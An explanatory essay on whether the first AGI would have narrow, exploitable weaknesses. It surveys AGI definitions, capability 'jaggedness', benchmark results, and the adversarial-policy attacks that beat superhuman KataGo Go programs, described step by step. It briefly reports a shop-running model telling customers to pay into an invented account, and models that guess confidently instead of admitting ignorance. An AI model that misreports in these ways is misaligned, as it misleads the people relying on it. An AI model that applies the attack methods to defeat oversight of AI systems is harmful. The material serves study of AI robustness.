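# Whether the first artificial general intelligence would have weaknesses that humans could exploit

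## What the question means

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, writing and learning a new subject. Several companies are trying to build one. Today's AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, and people have beaten or tricked some of the strongest by finding one thing they do badly. If the first AGI had a weakness like that, people might use it to stop the AGI if it were hostile, but criminals might also use it to turn an obedient AGI against its owners.

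Whether to expect such flaws depends partly on how AI systems learn and fail, and partly on what one agrees to call an AGI.

### Jagged profiles

An AI has a jagged profile when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs sharply from the human pattern. In 1988, before the term was used this way, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines need relatively little computation for high-level reasoning, which people find hard, and a great deal for perception, which people find effortless. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, as the forerunner of current work on uneven AI.

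The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of the consultants access to GPT-4, then the strongest available language model, and had others work without it. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work and finished it 25.1% faster. On a business problem designed to look no harder but lie beyond what GPT-4 could do, 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those also given a short lesson in how to prompt it. The paper called the boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier", and the consultants could not see it even in their own line of work. The experiment measured people using a model, but later writers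 applied the word to the model's own abilities.

People's abilities are uneven too. Morris and colleagues use a population of humans as the baseline and call a model smooth if its relative strengths and weaknesses match theirs, however high or low it scores overall. They also propose a jaggedness index to measure the mismatch. A system can therefore be jagged without being worse than people at anything. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, discusses this possibility in *The Shape of AI*, on the blog One Useful Thing. He attributes to Tomas Pueyo the view that AI is improving so fast that even its weak spots will end up above the human level, at which point the unevenness hardly matters. Mollick doubts this because the language models he was discussing could not permanently learn from new tasks, and he thinks a gap like that could persist in a system that is superhuman elsewhere.

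A narrow weakness would help a human opponent, meaning a failure confined to a small class of tasks or inputs in a system that otherwise performs well. An area where the system is weaker than it is elsewhere, but still better than humans, would be of little use to them.

### How low an AGI's weakest ability may be

Most definitions of AGI leave some room for failure. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition as matching or exceeding humans across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system could be very bad at a small minority of tasks and still meet either definition.

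*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The underlying formal measure is the Legg-Hutter score, which equates an agent's intelligence with its average performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. A high average can hide a severe weakness. If a system scores 0.9 on each of 1,000 equally weighted tasks and its score on one then drops to zero, its average falls only to 0.8991, even though its minimum is now zero. The report accepts that real systems may well be jagged relative to humans.

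Other researchers judge whether a system is AGI by its weakest abilities. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, grades systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" by comparing them with people. Morris, the framework's lead author, now writes with colleagues that the floor of a system's general capability determines its level. On this reading, being brilliant at mathematics would not raise the level of a system whose memory or planning remains poor.

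Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has asked for something similar. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he wanted "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he complained that systems able to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone phrased the question a certain way. According to The Tribune (2026), he added, "A true general intelligence system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness."

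If Hassabis's usage is adopted, the first AGI cannot have large holes, because a system with large holes would not be an AGI. It could still have narrow weaknesses, because in practice the minimum standard applies to broad categories of ability. Morris and colleagues remark that the leading theories of human cognition have about ten to twenty top-level categories. A score for a category such as "reading" or "reasoning" covers a huge number of separate inputs, so a system that reads superbly could fail badly on one peculiar kind of sentence with little effect on its reading score. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, which takes the system's worst result in each family of abilities over a whole set of test batteries and requires a minimum in every family. Even this would miss a flaw that no battery tests for.

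Human-level performance is also not a very high minimum. Ordinary people fall for frauds, misjudge probabilities and sign contracts they have not read. An AGI that was never worse than the median person could still have all of these failings, and a skilled swindler might be able to cheat it. So a strict definition rules out broad incompetence but still allows narrow weaknesses and familiar human ones.

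The first AGI is the earliest system to qualify, not an improved successor, so which system it is depends on the definition. If the definition requires a certain average level across abilities, a system can qualify early, while some of its abilities are still poor. If every ability must reach a minimum level, a system can't qualify until its weakest ability does, and by then it may be far above people in the rest. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks in any case, since existing models already are.

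Some people think the first AGI already exists. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and at the press briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the briefing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The same review lists Astra's uneven results, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics problems and 41.4% on a benchmark called AutomationBench. Scores on different tests do not share a scale, so these two figures alone cannot show that Astra is more uneven than a person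 would be. Astra's score on a single test can also depend on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing generality with level of intelligence. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the two, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore dates AGI to those early models. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since long before the current boom, says that present systems still do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn, or vast computing power to answer even a simple question. Fortune (2026) reported that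 at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis also called the systems of the day "nowhere near" human-level AGI. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese account of his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*.

Brockman's and Hassabis's usages lead to different research on weaknesses. If Astra is an AGI, researchers can look for its flaws today. If AGI is still some years off, the flaws of current models are evidence about it only to the extent that it will resemble them.

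A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at practically every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every domain. This definition leaves much less room for weaknesses, though "virtually" allows for a few.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on inputs chosen to make it fail. The two can differ greatly. If a system handles all but one in a million requests correctly, a user who sends it ordinary requests will probably never see an error. But an adversary, meaning a person or program that tries to make the system fail, needs to learn only one of the bad requests and can then send it every time, which raises the failure rate from 0.0001%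 to 100% without any change to the system.

Most benchmarks measure average performance. They score a system by the share of questions it answers correctly from a fixed list, which someone wrote before seeing the system. A high score is therefore good evidence of how the system performs in ordinary use, but weak evidence of how it would perform against someone looking for inputs that make it fail.

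### Exploitability

Game theory has an exact measure of how much an adversary can gain. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has a value, which is the expected result when both sides play as well as possible. The exploitability of a strategy is then

exploitability = (the best opponent's expected payoff against the strategy) − (the game's value to that opponent).

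For example, suppose a win in rock, paper, scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is symmetrical, so its value is 0. Suppose also that one player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always makes the same choice can expect the following score per round.

| Opponent always plays | From rock (½) | From paper (¼) | From scissors (¼) | Expected payoff |
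|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Playing paper every round is the best reply. Mixing the three choices averages the three rows, so it cannot do better. The rock-lover's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, a quarter of a point lost per round. A player who chose each option a third of the time would have an exploitability of zero.

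Some opponents will not expose a player's habit of favoring rock. Over a long series, the player will break even with someone who chooses each move at random with equal probability, and will beat someone who always plays scissors. A record of thousands of such rounds would suggest that the player had no weakness. A system's past results can mislead in the same way when none of its past opponents was trying to exploit it.

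The formula assumes the best possible opponent, with full knowledge of the strategy and unlimited time to think. Nobody can compute that opponent's play in a game as large as chess or Go. An attack that someone has found, like the one against Go programs, gives a lower bound on exploitability. Humans may be able to gain far less than the theoretical maximum. Most real conflicts are also not zero-sum and have no known value to subtract. Outside games, an exploitable weakness means, more loosely, a narrow weakness that an opponent can find, trigger at will and gain from.

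In a related idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to humans if it makes no error that humans could systematically predict in advance. Such an agent may still be wrong often, but people cannot tell beforehand in which direction, so they cannot bet against it, though a stronger AI perhaps could. Yudkowsky wrote much of the online reference work Arbital, where *Advanced agent properties* lists efficiency in every domain among the properties of a general superintelligence. A commenter on that page objected that many of the hard safety problems arise earlier, with systems "better than humans at some tasks and worse at others". The first AGI would be such a system under most of the definitions above.

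### Five conditions for a useful weakness

Humans can gain an advantage from a flaw only if five conditions all hold. Even if each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold only about 33% of the time. But a system may have many weaknesses, and its opponents may need only one that meets all five conditions.

1. The weakness exists. The system fails on some class of inputs or situations, at a level that a human opponent could take advantage of.

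2. People can find it. A hundred rounds would probably expose the rock-lover, with about 50 rocks where an even-handed player would average 33. A product on public sale gives strangers millions of chances to experiment. A hostile AGI might give very few, and might notice the experiments.

3. They can trigger it. A camera system that misreads a certain pattern is safe from anyone who cannot put that pattern in front of the camera.

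4. It matters to the outcome. Mollick writes that "a system is only as functional as its worst components", which is true of a job that needs every component. In a conflict, an AI that is bad at visual puzzles loses nothing unless its opponent can make the result depend on one, and it may be able to choose another route.

5. Nobody repairs it first. Mollick describes how AI companies concentrate on whichever weakness is holding their systems back, and how suddenly it can then disappear, as happened with mathematics. The system might also do the repairs. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced AGI, or perhaps a superintelligence, could direct its own learning at whatever it does badly until no relative deficit remained.

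## The uneven abilities of frontier models

The strongest AI models of late 2026 are the closest available evidence of what the first AGI would be like, and if Brockman is right, one of them already is an AGI. Their abilities are still uneven, but their specific weaknesses change quickly, and several standard examples from 2025 no longer apply.

### Strengths and gaps in late 2026

Mathematics is probably the clearest strength. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. GPT-6 Astra has solved almost all of the hardest FrontierMath problems and scores 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

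Scores on long practical tasks are lower. Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, and takes about 40 minutes on each. On FrontierCode 1.1, a model gets credit for a change to a real software project only if the project's maintainers would accept it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score, 56%. Models fail many of these tasks, but the results include no human score, so they do not show that people would do better.

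Visual puzzles used to be the favorite example of something easy for people and hard for AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, while the best AI systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025. This human advantage had gone by the time the survey appeared in July 2026, though the survey still counted it among the more durable ones. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on July 9 on its leaderboard, *Results*.

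Models took only a little longer to master ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor, in which the player gets a small game with no explanation of its rules or goal. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, and eight weeks later GPT-6 scored 99.95%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Part of the old weakness came from the software around the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of dropping them. With those changes, it also solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Astra depends on the software too, especially at low effort settings. It scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting when the software preserved its reasoning, but as low as 17.5% with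 ARC Prize's standard software, which carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to write. So Astra can work out the puzzles, but it is much worse at deciding what to write down for later. An opponent who could keep wiping its working state might bring the old weakness back.

The gap also persists in cheaper models. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November, scored 96.5% on the first set of ARC puzzles but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 2.82%.

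Evidence about long-run coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal for days, has become outdated. In the 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes a version of Claude that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It showed little interest in an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Margondai and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which every model tested in 2025 sometimes fell into a loop it could not escape. GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished Pokémon FireRed, a video game that takes many hours, so the newest models may not fail in the same way.

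A more general reason to expect trouble on long tasks is that small risks accumulate. METR measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Margondai and colleagues report that Toby Ord found METR's data consistent with a constant chance of failure per unit of time. If so, a system with a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task would have an 80% chance of finishing one of about two and a half hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of under seven minutes. A system that noticed and corrected its own mistakes would do better. But a system that finishes half of its long tasks could still fail far more often than a conflict might allow.

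Newer models are sometimes worse than older ones at particular tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher overall than its predecessor but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

### Guessing when ignorant

One weakness that is definitely still open in November 2026 is the habit of guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to test both what models know and whether they recognise what they do not know. The firm behind the test, Artificial Analysis, has since removed the questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct:

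hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 is also at 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon is at 4%.

The rate doesn't measure how often a model doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. The same arithmetic gives the following results per 100 questions.

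| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable has the best net score of any model, and someone with ordinary questions may well prefer it. But an adversary who knew Fable's weak subjects could ask only about those, and would get a false answer more than half the time. Carbon would usually decline to answer such questions.

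This is also a failure of efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense when people can predict which subjects a model will guess about and usually get wrong. The habit does not seem inevitable in language models, though, since Argon's rate is 4% and even LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. A developer who cared enough about the problem could probably reduce it a lot, though the model might then give fewer correct answers.

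### The jaggedness index

Individual test scores do not say how uneven a system is overall. The index that Morris and colleagues propose starts by comparing the model with people on each task. It takes the model's score, subtracts the human average, and divides by the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how widely people differ. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person:

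z = (model's score − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation

The next step clips these values. With a limit of 3, a model that is 40 standard deviations above the human mean counts as 3 above it, and one that is 10 below counts as 3 below. Without clipping, a single vastly superhuman ability would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped values over all N tasks:

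J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(z − average z)² ]

A smooth model, equally far above or below people at everything, has an index of zero.

Morris and colleagues examine how two older Google models perform on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, the first set of visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI series.

| Model and test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
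| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

No value needs clipping. With only two tasks, both values are equally far from their average, so the index is half the gap between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a gap of 3.01 and an index of about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, is better at both tasks and less jagged, with a gap of 1.82 and an index of 0.91.

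Two tasks are very weak evidence of a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration. Another pair of tests could have shown the opposite trend. The human baselines also differ, since people who enter a mathematics contest are a more select group than people who try visual puzzles. Because a perfect score counts as 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, a model that answered every question on both tests correctly would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47.

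Adding tasks would fix some of this, but the index would still be a poor guide to whether a human opponent has anything to exploit. For example, a system that scored 2 standard deviations above the human average on 19 tasks and 3 below it on a twentieth would have an index of 1.09. A system that scored 3 above on ten tasks and 0.82 above on the other ten would have the same index, even though the first system has a severe weakness and the second is better than the average person at every task.

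### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines an AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities separately, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

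On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. A system could therefore score 90 without being able to remember what it did the day before.

Most of GPT-5's profile is now out of date, but the gap in memory deserves more attention. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers often hide it by giving a model a huge amount of text to reread, instead of letting it learn. Software that preserves Astra's reasoning between moves is a similar workaround. It was good enough to beat ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't show it would be good enough for a job that lasted a year. Margondai and colleagues still list learning from a few examples and learning continually after release among the things that people do better.

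### Why abilities are uneven

Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives four reasons to expect AI to stay jagged for some time.

The first explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily check the answer, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A computer can check a program by running tests, but nobody can check a business strategy that way, because the result may take years to arrive and may depend on luck. Models have improved fastest in mathematics and coding, which fits this explanation well.

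Rewards can also explain the guessing. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Adam Kalai and others, who argue that common training and testing methods favor guessing confidently over admitting ignorance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. If a test counts only right answers, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and declining earns none, so the model should always guess. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, as in the net score above, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

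Toner's second reason is missing context. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but Toner describes a colleague whose knowledge is largely unwritten. The colleague manages research funds through awkward university websites with partly outdated guidance, and gets things done by knowing which person to call. A model that learned this for Georgetown would have to learn it again elsewhere.

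The third reason is hostility. Some people will try to make a model fail if it deals with the public or is used by an army, whereas a scientist who uses AI for research has no wish to do so. Toner expects AI to spread much more slowly in hostile settings, and mentions that prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in what an agent reads, remains a problem.

The last is physical work. Robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to a figure quoted by Margondai and colleagues. This is changing too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on an early Artificial Analysis test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world, and the firm is already looking for harder tasks. Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, so a first AGI could be clumsy and still qualify. Toner adds that cognitive and physical work are hard to separate. For example, an experienced chemist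 can advise a colleague over a video call only because of decades spent handling equipment.

These causes differ in how much they would help an opponent. Companies lose money when a model can't plan a project or use a website, so they have a strong reason to fix such gaps before or soon after a system counts as an AGI. They have less reason to fix failures that customers never encounter. Hostile settings therefore matter more, because opponents look for those failures. Toner allows that the gaps may eventually close, and that people who expect AI-run research to close them may be right.

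*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) traces unevenness to limited training effort. Training changes a model in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its errors on the training objective. The paper treats each step as a fixed amount of effort shared among the model's abilities. An ability that matters only to a part of the objective weighted at 1% gets roughly 1% of the push it would get at full weight. Training a larger model on the same objective would then raise most abilities without evening them out, while adding an objective for a neglected ability would help that ability catch up.

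The theory allows for abilities that help each other, as when practice at mathematics improves programming. The more they help each other, the less uneven the result. Shu and Wei report no experiment, and their main result depends heavily on the assumption that an ability improves in proportion to the effort it receives. Even then, unequal effort can produce equal abilities. An ability that received half as much effort as the rest would end up level with them if that effort came at a stage of training when effort had twice the effect. Their prediction about scale is still useful because researchers could test it.

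### Why users cannot see the gaps

The consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment could not tell which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for this difficulty and for why average scores make it worse.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, imagines all questions arranged along a line, with similar questions close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points. Between two of these points it makes the best estimate it can, which is a straight line from one known answer to the other, while the true answer wanders randomly. For a question at distance a from the known point on one side and b from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

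error = ab ÷ (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and greatest halfway between two adjacent known points, where it equals a quarter of the distance between them. Users do not know where these points are, so two questions that look alike to them may get answers of very different quality.

Gans uses a bridge with a safe span of 2 meters and a weak span of 8 meters to explain the trouble with averages. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. But a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. If anything over 6 meters is too dangerous, the engineer would wrongly conclude that the bridge is safe. Similarly, when the known points are placed at random, the gap around a typical question is on average twice as long as the average gap.

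Doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The walker is much safer but still spends 80% of the distance on the longer span. Similarly, more knowledge reduces the errors in Gans's model but doesn't change their relative unevenness, which would explain why models with excellent scores still make surprising mistakes.

Gans's users run into gaps by accident, whereas an adversary would aim for the middle of the longest one. Some extra arithmetic gives the size of the difference. With 1,000 randomly placed gaps, the longest is on average about 7.5 times the mean gap, and the error at its center is about 5.6 times the average error that ordinary users meet. If the AI learns twice as many points, the ordinary user's average error falls by half, but the worst error falls by only about 45%, so the ratio between them rises to about 6.1. If learning continued long enough, even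 the worst error would be smaller than a human's, and a human opponent could no longer exploit it.

An adversary has to find a gap in an AI's abilities before exploiting it. Gans shows that learning where an AI is reliable is slow when tasks vary in many ways at once, as real tasks do. This gives some protection, but less against an adversary, who needs to find only one gap, than the difficulty for ordinary users would suggest. Gans also assumes that gaps are random. In real systems, some gaps result from how developers trained the system, so a person who understands the training could guess where to look.

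### How training can leave gaps

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studies this in networks small enough to check completely. In each round, the network sees four weights, each placed in one of five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters, and it counts as low, neutral or high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. The network has to give the probabilities that the next round will be low, neutral or high. These are 50%, 25% and 25% when the switch is off, and 25%, 25% and 50% when it is on. To do this perfectly, the network must add up the weights in the first slot correctly and keep track of whether the switch is on.

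Tsiokos trained the networks only on the prediction and then examined what they had learned about the totals. A simple classifier applied to a network's internal state correctly identified the first slot's total 97–98% of the time, but did so only 5–10% of the time for the other four slots. The networks had learned only the part of the arithmetic needed for the prediction.

On average, the networks' predictions were within 0.0003 bits of the correct probabilities, far below the 0.01 bits that Tsiokos had set as the passing mark. But on specially constructed sequences of rounds, the largest error was about 0.25 on a different scale, half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The game's two sets of probabilities are 0.25 apart on this scale, so in the worst case a network with almost perfect average results did as badly as if it had the switch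 in the wrong position.

Tsiokos also tried several repairs. Feeding a network's own learned totals into its prediction reduced the number of boards it misread by a factor of between 1.3 and 17. Supplying the exact totals worked better. Networks misread between 10 and 317 boards when the totals were given as ordinary numbers, and at most two when each possible total had its own input. A component that had computed every total correctly stopped doing so after one more step of training on the prediction, unless Tsiokos shielded it from that training. Some errors remained even when the totals were perfect.

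These networks are tiny, and Tsiokos leaves open whether large ones fail for the same reasons. The boards the tiny networks misread clustered near the cutoffs between low, neutral and high, where a slightly wrong total changes the category. This suggests that the networks learned only an approximate version of the rule. An approximation is good enough almost everywhere else, so ordinary training does little to push a network toward the exact rule. Someone who knew the rule could work out where to attack without seeing the network play.

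## Go programs beaten by a strategy that loses to amateurs

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, has a narrow weakness that can make it lose almost every game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found it by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program plays so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The tiny networks that Tsiokos studied also performed very well on average but badly in their worst cases, but KataGo is a strong system that many professional players had used for years.

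### How KataGo learns and chooses its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one color form a group, which the opponent removes from the board by filling every empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search explores promising moves, the replies to them and so on, and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Each new position counts as one search step. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes stronger than any human at about 128 steps per move.

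The network learned by self-play, with KataGo playing tens of millions of games against itself. Training repeatedly adjusted the network so that its suggested moves came closer to the ones the search had chosen, and its estimate of the winner came closer to the actual result. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to imitate.

In self-play, each side gains by finding whatever the other does badly, and in some idealized versions the players provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee, partly because a program learns little about positions that rarely arise when it plays itself.

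### Training against a fixed victim

Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training method but replaced self-play with games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program, the adversary, learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

An ordinary Go program searches ahead as if its opponent chose moves the same way it does. The adversary's search instead ran KataGo's network on each position where it was KataGo's turn and used the result as the likely reply.

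An adversary with random starting weights would lose every game to the full KataGo and would have trouble learning from those losses. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against weak early versions of KataGo, whose whole training history is public. Each time the adversary was winning often enough, they moved it to a stronger version. Once it reached the strongest network, they gradually gave that network more search, up to 131,072 steps per move.

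The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### Tricking KataGo into passing

Training the first adversary took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules used, a player gets no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it, so the single corner was enough to win. On average, KataGo estimated after its last move that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86 when the adversary passed.

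KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Some people thought it was following the human custom of agreeing at the end of the game that such stray stones are dead, but Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that imitate this custom. The attack still had little practical value because it stopped working once KataGo searched at least 32 steps per move.

It was also easy to block. Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games. But the repair created a new weakness. Sometimes both players should leave part of the board alone, because whoever moves there first loses stones. The repaired KataGo could not pass in such a position, so it made the losing move. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, although it lost to the unrepaired KataGo.

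### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the repaired KataGo. This took about a million games and 2,223 processor-days, which they estimate is just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The resulting adversary used a completely different strategy, which works even when KataGo searches deeply.

The adversary begins with a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside. When it fills the last empty point next to the ring, it captures the whole ring, and KataGo has usually lost too much to recover.

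In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. The adversary started its inner group on move 20 and its encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, more than 100 moves later, and even a person who had played for only a few months might have seen how. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

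| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing repair in the first two rows but not in the last two. Without the repair, it did slightly worse at 4,096 steps, losing 97.3% of 1,000 games. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true figure could be from about 58% to 84%.

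These results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each side plays black equally often, the game's value is 0. An opponent who wins 97.3% of games then has an expected payoff of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 steps is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. At ten million steps, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.44.

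More search helps in some positions. An expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 steps of search, and with 500,000 steps it found a winning move in eight of them. But these positions came from an earlier version of the adversary. The final version had trained against deeper search, and its traps took longer to play out. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million steps per move and let it search each for a billion steps, and it chose a losing move in all five.

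### Who beats whom

People usually think of strength at Go as a single scale, such as Elo, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives figures that put this KataGo network at about 5,124 when it searches 4,096 steps per move. The world's top player was rated 3,845 in 2022. If both ratings are right, that player could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against the network.

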